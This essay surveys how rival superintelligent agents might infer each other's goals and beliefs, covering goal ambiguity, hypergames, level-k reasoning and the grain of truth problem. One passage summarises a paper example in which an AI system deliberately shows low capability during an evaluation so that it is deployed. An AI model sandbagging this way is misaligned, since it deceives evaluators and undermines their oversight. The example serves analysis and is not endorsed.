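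Choosing the simplest explanation can't even tell us whether the agent wants something or its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, their negatives fit it too, and take a program of almost the same length. A chess player that keeps winning may want to win and be good at it, or it may want to lose and be so bad at losing that it wins every game.

These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the explanations people would find sensible are more complex than the absurd ones. Much of their argument relies on the messiness of human biases, so it may apply less to a superintelligent agent if its planning is closer to some simple ideal.

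An observer that only wants to forecast its rival's behaviour doesn't have to choose between these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation the policy covers. It needs to know the rival's goals when it has to predict a response to something new or decide which concession would be worth offering.

### What narrows the field

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. They call these normative assumptions. They took the fact that people often agree about each other's motives as evidence that people share such assumptions. Two superintelligent agents with different origins might not share them.

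The most useful assumption about a superintelligent rival is probably that it is competent: it usually chooses well by its own standards. This rules out the explanation that a winning chess player won by accident. It also makes varied observations much more informative. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that if an agent always acts optimally, observing it in environments with every possible set of rules reveals its goals, apart from harmless differences such as doubling every reward. No rival will go through all of those environments, but observing it in a few well-chosen ones can still help.

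An agent that helps another may care about the other's welfare, or it may simply benefit from the result. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled agents that weigh their own welfare against that of others, and found that placing these agents in varied groups made it possible to reliably tell the two motives apart.

An observer can separate goals from beliefs by holding the beliefs fixed. If both players in the two-table game knew that a round used Table A, the row player's move would be evidence only about what it wanted. An agent could create a similar situation by showing its rival evidence that the rival can check. However, a rival that recognised the test could change its behaviour while it lasted.

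### When each agent is wrong about the other

Every type listed so far understands the game, but a real rival may be mistaken about what the observer wants, or even about which game the two are playing. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) credits Bennett with a theory of such cases, called hypergames, in which each player has its own subjective version of the game. At level 0, the ordinary case, every player has the true game in mind. At level 1, the players' versions differ and no player is aware of it. At level 2, each player also has beliefs about the other's version.

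Trencsenyi's program starts from an unexpected outcome and searches for subjective games that would make that outcome reasonable. It lists the versions of the game each player might have had in mind and keeps those that pass a chosen test. The strict test requires the outcome to be a Nash equilibrium in every player's version. A weaker test requires only that each player's own move belong to some equilibrium of that player's version.

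The prisoner's dilemma shows how many explanations such a search can leave. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because either player could earn 5 by switching to defecting. It would be an equilibrium if both players preferred cooperating to taking advantage of a cooperator. A player's version of the game contains a ranking of the four outcomes for itself and another for its opponent. Without ties, there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible versions, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in 144 of them. Since each player has its own version, 144 × 144 = 20,736 pairs of versions explain mutual cooperation. A faster computer could list them sooner, but the observer would still need other evidence to choose among them.

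*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends influence diagrams, which are graphs that show the chance events, decisions and payoffs in a situation and what each agent observes before it decides. In the extension, each agent can have its own diagram and beliefs about the other's diagram.

In their example, an AI system is wrong about which evaluation it is undergoing. Its capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system chooses which level to demonstrate, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can already see the true capability and is testing for honesty. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

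The system believes that it is in a test for dangerous capabilities. It thinks that the human can't see its capability, and that the human gains 1 from deploying a weak system and loses 5 from deploying a strong one. So it always demonstrates low capability. This works in the game it imagines, because a human who learned nothing from the demonstration would still gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average by deploying. In the real game, the human sees the deception whenever the capability is high and refuses to deploy. The system expects to earn 1 every time but averages 0.8, and it could have earned 1 every time by being honest.

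If a strong system acts weak in the test, a human who assumes it understood the test would probably conclude that it doesn't want to be deployed. In fact, it wants to be deployed but has misread the situation. This is the same ambiguity between goals and beliefs, but here the mistaken belief is about the game itself.

No common prior fits this example. The AI system gives the true situation probability zero, so a common prior would have to do the same, but the human is certain of that situation. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook's observation that situations with a common prior have measure zero among all possible situations, which roughly means that beliefs picked at random would almost never fit a common prior.

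Nash equilibrium is also a poor guide here. The likely outcome, in which a strong system pretends to be weak and the human turns it down, isn't an equilibrium of either agent's game. Foxabbott and colleagues proved that the combined structure has equilibria when it is finite and the agents forget nothing, but some of them make little sense. In one, the human would act at random in the game the AI system imagines. The human expects to lose nothing by this, since it is sure that it isn't in that game, but the system has no reason to expect a rational human to act that way. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest working with belief hierarchies of limited depth instead, and calculating best responses from the lowest level up.

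### Inferring what each agent believes the other wants

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) measure such mistakes in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*. Earlier methods, which they call level-1, estimate each agent's goal by assuming that the agents already know each other's goals. Their level-2 method estimates both each agent's goal and what each agent thinks the other wants.

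With two agents, the observer has to infer each agent's goal and each agent's estimate of the other's goal, four quantities in all.

1. The observer guesses all four.
2. For each agent, it solves the game that the agent thinks it is in, and takes only that agent's own moves from the solution.
3. It puts the two sets of moves together and compares the result with what the agents actually did.
4. It calculates how a small change in each guess would affect the error, adjusts the guesses to reduce it, and repeats.

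This search can end at a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues proved that the error isn't a bowl-shaped function of the guesses, even in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which are among the easiest to analyse. In their proof, two wrong guesses have errors of 0.061 and 0.603. The guess halfway between them has an error of 0.404, which is higher than their average of 0.332, and this can't happen on a bowl-shaped surface. An agent with more computing power could start the search from many more points.

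They tried the method on three-step, two-player games of this kind and increased the mismatch between the players' estimates. When the mismatch was large, the level-2 method fitted the behaviour better than the level-1 method. This isn't surprising, since the level-2 method can reproduce any level-1 explanation and many others.

In their other test, Khan and colleagues simulated two cars on a two-lane road four metres wide. Both cars have the same target position, the middle of one lane, one metre from the edge of the road. One car is already there, and the second starts 3.2 metres from that edge. The cars must stay at least two metres apart. Across 64 simulations, each car's estimate of the other's target varied between 0.5 and 4 metres. When both estimates were right, the second car changed lanes safely. Moderate errors sometimes led to aggressive manoeuvres, and larger ones often left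 the cars deadlocked. An observer using the level-1 method might infer from a deadlock that both cars were trying to stay in their lanes.

In one case that began with a deadlock, an observer tracked the cars for 15 seconds using position readings with a typical error of 0.1 metres. Both methods eventually found the cars' true goals. At first, the level-2 method also wrongly inferred that each car thought the other was heading for the middle of the road, which would have explained the deadlock. Once the second car began to change lanes, the estimate of its belief about the first car quickly became correct. The estimate of the first car's belief pointed to the right lane but never fully reached the true value. By then the cars had separated, and the first car's belief no longer affected how it drove.

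More computing power wouldn't have recovered that value, because the readings no longer depended on it. The observer would have needed to see the cars close together again, or to bring them close together itself.

The test is also much easier than inferring a rival's goals and knowledge, because the observer is a third party that neither car tries to model or mislead, and each car's goal is a single number. Each car also assumes that the other sees the same game it does, so despite the paper's title, the setup is close to what Trencsenyi calls a level-1 hypergame.

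### Signs of a bad candidate list

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the observer's list, so the observer can become nearly certain of one type even if they are all wrong. Suppose the row player chooses Top 70% of the time under either table, but the column player expects 80% under Table A and 30% under Table B. After 100 rounds with 70 Tops and 30 Bottoms, the column player would put the odds on Table A at about 30 trillion to one, even though the moves contain no information about the table. If the table is really B, the column player will now choose Right every time and lose 1 whenever its rival chooses Bottom. It won't notice the loss, because the players don't see the payoffs.

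The observer could notice that its predictions are inaccurate. A row player that chooses Top with 80% probability has only about a 1% chance of choosing it 70 or fewer times in 100 rounds. One such result might be bad luck. If unlikely results continue while the observer remains almost certain of the rival's type, the true type probably isn't among those the observer is considering.

The softmax rule can fail in a similar way, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. It treats mistakes as random, so a rival that keeps making the same mistake can look as if it wanted the result. They also cite earlier work in which a wrong model of a person's goals led to confident but disastrous decisions. Albrecht and Stone write that predictions can become very unreliable when the modeller doesn't know which factors the other agent's decisions depend on and can't reconstruct them from the history. Some methods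 handle this by treating the choice of factors as another unknown.

Adding even an unlikely candidate can greatly change the column player's conclusion. Suppose it had given a starting probability of 5% to a rival that chooses Top 70% of the time whatever the table. After the same 100 rounds, the probability it assigns to Table A would be 0.68 instead of nearly 1. After 200 rounds with the same proportion of Tops, it would be 0.52. An agent with more computing power can include more candidates, but if its rival deliberately imitates one of them, no surprising behavior will warn the agent.

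## Choosing how many layers of reasoning to run

A rival may choose its moves by predicting what its observer will do, which brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs. An agent that works through these layers one at a time has to stop somewhere, and its move often depends on where it stops.

### The rock-paper-scissors cycle

Level-k reasoning is the simplest account of layered reasoning. A level-0 player follows some fixed rule without thinking about its opponent. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is at level 0 and plays the best response. A level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on.

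Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors level 0 always plays rock. Level 1 then plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. A player one level above its opponent wins every round, a player two levels above loses (level 2's scissors lose to level 0's rock, for example), and a player three levels above ties. The pattern then repeats, so a player four levels above wins.

Extra depth therefore does not by itself help a player win this game. A level-2 player would lose to a level-0 opponent every time, however much computing power it had. To win, a player needs to estimate how many layers the opponent runs and choose the move that beats that level.

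In the two-table game, suppose the column player starts by choosing at random. A row player that reasons one level deeper plays whichever row can score under the table it has seen, and averages 0.5 per round. A column player one level deeper than that infers the table from the first move, then always picks the column where it loses nothing. A row player that reasons deeper still could choose a misleading first move.

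Level-k players are certain that their opponent is exactly one level below them. In the cognitive hierarchy model (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), a player thinks its opponent could be at any lower level, and weights each level by how common it is. *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) reports that Camerer and colleagues put about 20% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, with fewer at each higher level.

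With these figures, a level-2 player expects rock 38% of the time and paper 62%. Scissors would earn it 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 on average, while paper would earn 0.38, since it beats rock and ties with paper. Because the level-2 player is unsure of its opponent's depth, it chooses paper, as level 1 does, and beats level 0 instead of overshooting with scissors and losing. Level 3 then expects paper 74% of the time and switches to scissors.

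Both models depend heavily on what level 0 does, and Devaine and colleagues acknowledge that this starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors correctly works out that its rival stops at level 1. The agent assumes that level 0 plays rock, so it expects the rival to play paper and chooses scissors. If the rival instead assumed that level 0 plays scissors, it plays rock and wins. Two superintelligent agents with different origins might well make different assumptions about level 0.

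### One nested update

In a long contest, an agent also has to keep track of what its rival has learned. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed interactive POMDPs (2005) for this. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent acting in a world it can only partly see. The agent holds a probability distribution over the states of the world and revises it after each action and observation. In the interactive version, the unknown state also includes the other agent's beliefs and how it chooses its actions.

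Leaving out the other agent's goals, the possible beliefs at each level are

B₀ = Π(S), and Bₖ = Π(S × Bₖ₋₁),

where S is the set of possible states of the world and Π again stands for the set of all probability distributions. Mertens and Zamir's set of types, T = Π(S × T), has no bottom layer. Here the layers start at 0 and stop at k, so a computer can in principle work through them.

For example, suppose the row player in the two-table game has seen Table A and thinks it could be facing either of two column players. One picks Left or Right at random. The other learns from the row player's moves. It expects the row player to choose Top 80% of the time under Table A and 30% under Table B, and it chooses columns by the softmax rule with β of about 2.2. The row player gives each possible opponent a probability of one half and plays Top in the first round.

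1. The row player works out what each candidate now believes. The random player has no beliefs to revise. The learner's belief in Table A has risen from 0.50 to 0.73.
2. The row player predicts each candidate's next move. The learner expects Left to cost it 0.73 × 0.8 = 0.58 and Right to cost it 0.27 × 0.7 = 0.19, so it will choose Right about 70% of the time. The random player will choose Right half the time.
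3. In the second round, the row player sees Right. The probability that it is facing the learner rises to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.58.

The row player now has a belief about the column player's belief, which it formed by running the column player's update inside its own. A column player one level higher would have to run all three steps for every row player it thought possible. If the agents also made private observations, each would have to average over everything the other might have seen.

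### What each layer costs

Suppose an agent considers ten candidate models at each layer, and each candidate can hold any of the ten views of the layer below. Five layers then produce 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. By this count, an agent needs ten times as much computing power to add one layer and a million times as much to add six. Six more layers would be plenty against a person, but they wouldn't give the agent much of a lead over a rival that had increased its computing power by the same amount.

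Mistakes also build up. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a learning agent that models its opponent at several levels of reasoning. The agent fits a first model to the opponent's past moves, then simulates the game to find the opponent's best replies to the agent's own policy. It trains the model further on those replies to get the next level, and repeats. Yu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in the agent's estimate of how well it will do, and this limit grows with the number of levels. Longer simulations give better replies if the simulator is accurate, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of steps, and any errors in the simulator compound.

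*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studies how such mistakes affect which reasoners do well. It uses the Centipede Game, in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of the pot, which ends the game, or lets the pot grow. A player who expects its opponent to take at a certain step does better by taking one step earlier. So a player who starts by assuming that people take at step 3, and then reasons for two layers, will take at step 1.

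In one set of evolutionary simulations, each layer of reasoning had a fixed chance of ending up one step too early or too late. The simulation that best matched experiments with people had an error rate of about 19% per layer. At that rate, a player has about a 35% chance of getting through five layers without a mistake. Higher error rates favoured shallower reasoners, and the populations that evolved at the best-fitting settings consisted mostly of players who reasoned to a limited depth.

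A superintelligent agent would presumably make fewer reasoning mistakes, so more layers would be worth running. But if it is wrong about level 0, the error will affect every layer above, however careful the reasoning.

### Why an agent cannot contain its equal

A level-k agent models only opponents up to level k − 1. If it adds a level-k opponent to its list, it becomes a level-(k + 1) agent. For two rivals each to contain a correct model of the other, each would have to be at least one level deeper than the other, which is impossible. More computing power raises k for either agent, but it can't give both of them a correct model. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, likewise note that a player whose prior beliefs assume a limit on its opponent's depth of reasoning can't represent the intentions of anyone more sophisticated.

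Devaine and colleagues simulated games between equals. They call their players k-ToM agents, after theory of mind, the psychologists' term for attributing beliefs and desires to others. A 0-ToM agent only tracks how often its opponent chooses each option. A 1-ToM agent assumes that its opponent is a 0-ToM agent and infers that opponent's beliefs from its choices. An agent at level 2 or above also has to learn which of the lower levels its opponent is at.

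The agents played hide and seek, which is the same game as matching pennies. When two agents of the same level (2, 3 or 4) played each other, each almost always concluded that the other was one level below it, and their predictions were no better than chance. A 0-ToM agent playing against a 1-ToM agent predicted nearly every move wrongly.

An agent may still be able to predict a rival it can't represent. In the rock-paper-scissors example, levels 1 and 4 both play paper, so an agent that models its opponent as level 1 will predict a level-4 opponent perfectly until that opponent changes level. Because the agent has the wrong explanation for the moves, it may not know what would make the rival change.

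### Estimating the rival's depth

The obvious way to estimate a rival's depth is to check which level has best predicted its recent moves. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) built simulated players that do this. Their zero-order player expects its opponent to repeat the move that opponent has made most often. A first-order player considers how a zero-order opponent would react to the player's own past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if the player has mostly played paper, such an opponent will choose scissors, so the player should choose rock. A second-order player considers how a first-order opponent would act, and so on.

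Each player has a confidence score for every order of reasoning above zero. In one worked example, a player estimates from past moves that the opponent has a 30% chance of playing paper. First-order reasoning predicts paper, and the player's confidence in that reasoning is 0.9. The player combines the two to estimate the chance of paper at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, and plays scissors.

The opponent does play paper, so the confidence score rises. The player's learning speed, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far it rises. At a speed of 0.6, the score moves 60% of the way to 1, from 0.9 to 0.96. A wrong prediction would have cut it by 60%, to 0.36. The score for a deeper order rises only when that order was right and the shallower orders of reasoning about the opponent were wrong. This makes players less likely to overestimate their opponent.

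Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder, which won the first international rock-paper-scissors programming competition, also switches between levels. If one of its prediction methods predicts rock, the program could play paper. An opponent that foresaw this would play scissors, so the program could play rock instead. An opponent that foresaw that would play paper, so the program could play scissors. The next step leads back to paper, so these three choices cover every depth of reasoning.

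The program also applies the same prediction method to its own past moves, in case the opponent is using it too, which gives three more versions. It tracks how well each version would have done in recent rounds and plays the move from the best one, so it doesn't have to decide how many layers of reasoning its opponent uses. Yu and colleagues' agent instead uses Bayes' rule to weight its imagined opponents and acts on the mixture, so it adjusts less abruptly.

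How much evidence an agent needs depends on the game. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters each do best by catching a stag together, but either can catch a less valuable rabbit alone. The researchers count levels of reasoning from 1, where a player ignores the other's goals. In their simulation, the hunters moved along a line of 16 positions, with the rabbit at position 4 and the stag at position 12. Hunters reasoning at low levels went for the rabbit, while those at higher levels went for the stag.

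An observer who knew the first hunter's level needed about 60 moves to identify the second hunter's level, because the first stretch of the path leads to both animals. In another run, both hunters adjusted their levels as they played. The first could model opponents up to level 4, and the second only up to level 3. Within about 20 moves, the first hunter had worked out how deeply the second would reason and was playing one level above it.

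Yoshida and colleagues also had six people play 40 rounds each with a computer-controlled hunter that used level 1 in some blocks and level 5 in others. A model of a player who adapts to the other's level fitted people's choices better than a model of a player who keeps to a fixed level. In the best-fitting model, the player could represent opponents up to level 5. But the computer never went above level 5, so people had no reason to go beyond level 6.

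In the simulated hunt, hunters reasoning at level 4 or higher valued the available positions in almost the same way. An observer couldn't tell these levels apart by watching the hunters' moves, but would gain little by doing so. In rock-paper-scissors, every extra level changes the move, so an error of one level can turn a win into a tie.

### When depth pays

De Weerd and colleagues matched players against opponents who reasoned one order lower to find out how much the extra depth helps. Each rock-paper-scissors match lasted 20 rounds, and they averaged the results of 500 matches for each combination of learning speeds. They also used Limited Bidding, a game in which each player has five tokens, numbered 1 to 5, and plays one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round.

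| Orders of reasoning | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First against zero | First-order player wins on average unless it learns very slowly, and wins almost every round when both learn fast | First-order player wins on average at almost any learning speed |
| Second against first | Slightly smaller advantage | Average score 0.13 lower than for first against zero |
| Third against second | Small advantage, and a fast learner can lose to a slow one | Barely ahead |
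| Fourth against third | The faster learner wins | No advantage |

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so players who reason at deeper orders might have no new predictions left to make. De Weerd and colleagues tested this with a five-move version in which exactly one move beats each move. Third-order players still had only a small advantage over second-order ones, so the number of moves can't be the whole explanation.

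They also tried a five-move version in which each move loses to two others. A player who correctly predicts its opponent's expectations still doesn't know which of two equally good replies the opponent will choose. This makes a rival with several equally good options harder to predict at any depth of reasoning, and the benefit of reasoning about the opponent generally shrank. In an earlier version of these simulations, described in de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, a first-order player's best score against a zero-order opponent fell from 0.9 to 0.3, where 1 means winning every round.

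Devaine and colleagues found a larger benefit from depth. They paired agents from 0-ToM to 4-ToM in every combination, ran each pairing 500 times, and compared earnings after 512 rounds. In hide and seek, the deeper agent always earned more. The results probably differ because De Weerd and colleagues' players assume that their opponent learns at the same speed as they do, whereas k-ToM agents above level 0 try to infer how their opponent learns. An extra layer is probably worth more to an agent that gets the lower layers right.

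Even so, the deeper agent gained less as the gap in depth grew. It has more possible opponents to tell apart using the same moves, so its predictions are less accurate. Devaine and colleagues describe this as an informational cost. More computing power doesn't reduce it much, because the agent lacks evidence about its opponent.

People seem to reason only one or two layers deep, and the usual explanation is that deeper thinking takes too much effort. Devaine and colleagues asked whether limited depth could be the best choice even if thinking took no effort. They simulated populations of agents that played games, in which the agents that earned more became more common. When all the games were hide and seek, the agents died out in order of depth, starting with 0-ToM and then 1-ToM, until only the deepest were left.

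The result changed when the agents played a coordination game, in which both earn most by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Agents gained nothing by reasoning beyond level 2, and the population settled into a mixture of 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents. The same could happen in populations that played both kinds of game, and the longer the games lasted, the smaller the share of coordination games needed to be.

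The argument for limited depth therefore relies on cooperation and doesn't apply to rivals whose interests are completely opposed. It could apply to two superintelligent agents that compete over most things but both want to avoid, say, destroying the network they run on.

An agent can also lose by failing to consider that its opponent reasons at all. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had 26 people play 60-round games against four programs. One picked randomly but favoured one option 65% of the time, and the others were 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents. Everyone played each program twice, once with instructions that described a game of hide and seek against other players, and once with instructions that described a choice between two slot machines. The programs and the feedback were the same in both versions.

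When people thought they were playing against someone, they finished with an average of 1.79 more wins than losses, compared with 1.28 more losses than wins when they thought they were playing slot machines. The description made no difference against the biased random program and the most difference against the 1-ToM agent. People who expected an opponent broke even with the 2-ToM agent and beat the other three programs on average. So people made better use of the same evidence when they already suspected that a mind was behind it.

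### Equals on the same cycle

Suppose two superintelligent rivals play rock-paper-scissors, and each can run up to a thousand layers of reasoning. Each uses the other's recent moves to estimate how many layers it is running. If one settles on 10 layers, the other moves to 11 and starts winning. The first notices and moves to 12, and so on. Both could soon be running hundreds of layers, but they would still be cycling through rock, paper and scissors in the same order.

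The agent that notices a change first has the advantage in this chase, much as in the matches between third- and fourth-order players. A superintelligent agent would adapt far sooner than a person could, but it has no such lead against an equal. If both run the same program, each must average zero, since whatever one wins the other loses.

Either rival can stop trying to out-reason the other and choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. As with the 50/50 mixture in matching pennies, its opponent then gains nothing from deeper reasoning, but the random player also gives up the chance to exploit a predictable rival. De Weerd and colleagues note that random play earned only an average score in the programming competitions, where stronger programs could profit from weaker ones.

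## When each agent predicts an agent that is predicting it

An agent can look for whatever method best predicts its rival's next move, and respond to the predicted move, without working out how many layers deep the rival's reasoning goes. But the rival chooses its moves in the same way, so if it can work out what the agent expects, it has a reason to do something else.

### Doing the opposite

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies has a program that reads the history of play and predicts whether its rival will show heads or tails next. The program can be arbitrarily sophisticated, provided it always finishes. If the rival has a copy, it can run the program on the same history and show the opposite of the prediction, so that the program is wrong in every round.

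Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Cantor used one to prove that no list can contain every infinite sequence of two symbols. If the sequences are the rows of a table, changing every symbol on the diagonal produces a sequence that differs from each row in at least one place.

Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions doesn't help the program much. The rival can show tails whenever the program rates heads at 50% or more, and heads otherwise. The program then never gives more than 50% to the side the rival shows, so the matcher would do at least as well by assuming that both sides are equally likely.

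To reproduce an agent's prediction, a rival must know the agent's program and have time to run it. A rival with a minute to choose can't finish a prediction that takes an hour of computing, but an agent can't expect that advantage over an equal. The agent can keep its program secret, though the rival may be able to reconstruct it from the agent's past moves.

If each agent tries to run the other's program, neither finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes player 1 simulating player 2 simulating player 1, without end. The paper compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned by imagining what Westley expects him to think. More computing power doesn't help, because the two agents still can't both predict correctly and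 win.

### Learning with a grain of truth

Two rivals that can't predict each other's every move may still learn the right probabilities for those moves. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which they do. Its players repeat the same game forever, see every move, and care somewhat less about later rounds than earlier ones. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about which strategy its opponent will follow over the whole game. It updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to them.

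Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's starting beliefs contain a grain of truth, both players eventually predict future play accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign some positive probability to the strategy the opponent really follows.

A simple case shows why even a tiny grain is enough. Suppose the rival follows a deterministic strategy, and the agent gave that strategy a starting probability of one in a million. The probability that the agent's starting beliefs assign to all the moves so far can never fall below one in a million, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. Each time the agent gives the rival's actual move a probability of 50% or less, this total falls by at least half. Twenty halvings would take it below one in a million, so this can happen in at most 19 rounds, however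 long the game lasts. With a starting probability of one in 10³⁰, the limit is only 99 rounds.

The rival that always does the opposite breaks this limit, because the agent gives the rival's actual move a probability of 50% or less in every round. The agent must therefore have given that rival's strategy a probability of zero from the start. Yet the strategy is an ordinary program that takes only slightly more computing than the agent's own predictions. So any agent that computes its predictions must give zero probability to at least one strategy that a program could follow.

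An agent can also predict its rival accurately without learning the hidden information. In the two-table game, the column player could learn exactly how often its rival chooses Top and still know nothing about the table. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't cover the column player anyway, because that player doesn't know its own payoffs.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated their condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The set also includes a strategy that never defects first.

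With the payoffs used earlier, each player earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other earns nothing. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now. An agent thinks its rival will either start defecting in round 10 or never defect first. If the agent starts defecting in round 9, it earns 5 and then 1 per round, worth 5 + 9 = 14 in total. If it waits for the rival to defect first, it expects 30 − 18.9p, where p is the probability that the rival defects in round 10. Waiting is better unless p is above about 85%.

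Whichever the agent chooses, its plan is another strategy of the same kind. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this holds for any starting beliefs over the set. Two such players therefore always have a grain of truth about each other, and they either cooperate forever or, after some round, both defect forever.

Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is enough to put an agent's best response outside the set of strategies its rival considers. An agent that thinks it might be facing tit for tat may want to cooperate again after a round of mutual defection, to see whether the rival will follow, and no strategy in the enlarged set does that. Enlarging the set again gives both agents still more possibilities to respond to.

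The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best responses of agents who consider every strategy in it. As Leike and colleagues note, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than what it is learning about, but neither of two equal rivals is more powerful than the other.

### Why the truth is hard to include

Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that a set of strategies can't have certain attractive properties all at once. His results concern repeated games such as matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player that must commit to a definite move does worse than one that can see its opponent's move first. Wyeth and colleagues list the properties:

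- **Learnability:** each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, produce another strategy in the set.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that only takes actions the random strategy would take with more than some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each agent can always find a strategy in the set that is close to a best response.

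Matching pennies shows how these conflict. Suppose the matcher's best response to its beliefs is a deterministic strategy. By symmetry, the set includes a rival strategy that shows the opposite side every time. The matcher loses every round against that rival, although it would win every round if it had learned to predict the rival and responded to its predictions. So either the matcher never learns to predict this rival, or its strategy wasn't a best response. The argument only works if the matcher's strategy is deterministic, since no rival strategy can reliably show the opposite of a fair coin toss, so purity is the natural property to give up.

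Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, assumed that players are perfectly rational but unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose a small random amount is added to each payoff in matching pennies, so that the matcher gets 1.02 for matching on heads. The matcher is then indifferent between heads and tails only if it expects its rival to show heads with a probability of exactly 2/4.02, or about 49.75%. At any other probability, one side of the coin is strictly better, and a perfectly rational matcher always chooses it. Since the added amount could have been any number in a range, the chance that the matcher's expectation exactly equals the probability that makes it indifferent is zero.

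The rival is in the same position, so neither player randomises. If both had learned to predict each other, each would exploit the other's definite choice, but they cannot both do so at once. Foster and Young describe a feedback loop in which a player's attempt to predict its opponent affects its own moves, and the opponent's reaction to those moves makes the prediction wrong. The predicted probabilities are substantially off for a fraction of the time that never shrinks to zero. Foster and Young proved that no learning rule avoids this in such games.

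Two superintelligent rivals would probably not know each other's payoffs exactly, so the assumption about payoffs seems reasonable for them. The result also depends on perfect rationality. Against a rival that shows heads half the time, the matcher would lose only 0.005 per round by tossing a fair coin instead of always showing heads. If both agents accepted such tiny losses, each could predict the other's probabilities correctly. Foster and Young's result also concerns agents that learn only from observed actions, so evidence from messages or inspections could help.

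Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a difficulty that exists before any learning begins. An agent's "assumption" is its strongest belief, the one that implies all its others. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If we then ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, both yes and no lead to a contradiction.

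If she believes Bob's assumption is wrong, the assumption she attributes to him is correct. She can see that it is, so she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, the assumption she attributes to him is false. She can see that too, so she does believe it is wrong. Either answer leads to its opposite, so no one can hold this combination of beliefs.

Brandenburger and Keisler proved that any model of two agents' beliefs must leave out some assumption that the agents could describe, if the language for describing beliefs includes ordinary first-order logic. This is consistent with Mertens and Zamir's result that a complete set of types exists, because their types assign probabilities to a restricted family of events, and a logical language can describe assumptions outside that family. More computing power doesn't remove the limit, because it comes from the logic. It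 is unclear how often the limit would matter in a real contest, since an agent can make most practical predictions without using such assumptions.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

Leike and colleagues avoid these results by giving every agent access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above p. The given program may itself consult the oracle, and may even be the one making the query.

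The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. It needs this freedom to handle cases such as a program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

1. If the oracle always says yes, the program always outputs 0. The probability of a 1 is then zero, and the answer should have been no.
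2. If the oracle always says no, the program always outputs 1, and the answer should have been yes.
3. If the oracle says yes 60% of the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of 40%. That is below one half, so the oracle should always have said no. Any other uneven split fails in the same way.
4. If the oracle says yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The probability is now equal to p, where the oracle is allowed to randomise, so its behaviour is consistent.

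This program behaves like the rival that runs the matcher's predictor and does the opposite. With an oracle, the only consistent prediction is 50/50, which the rival can't exploit.

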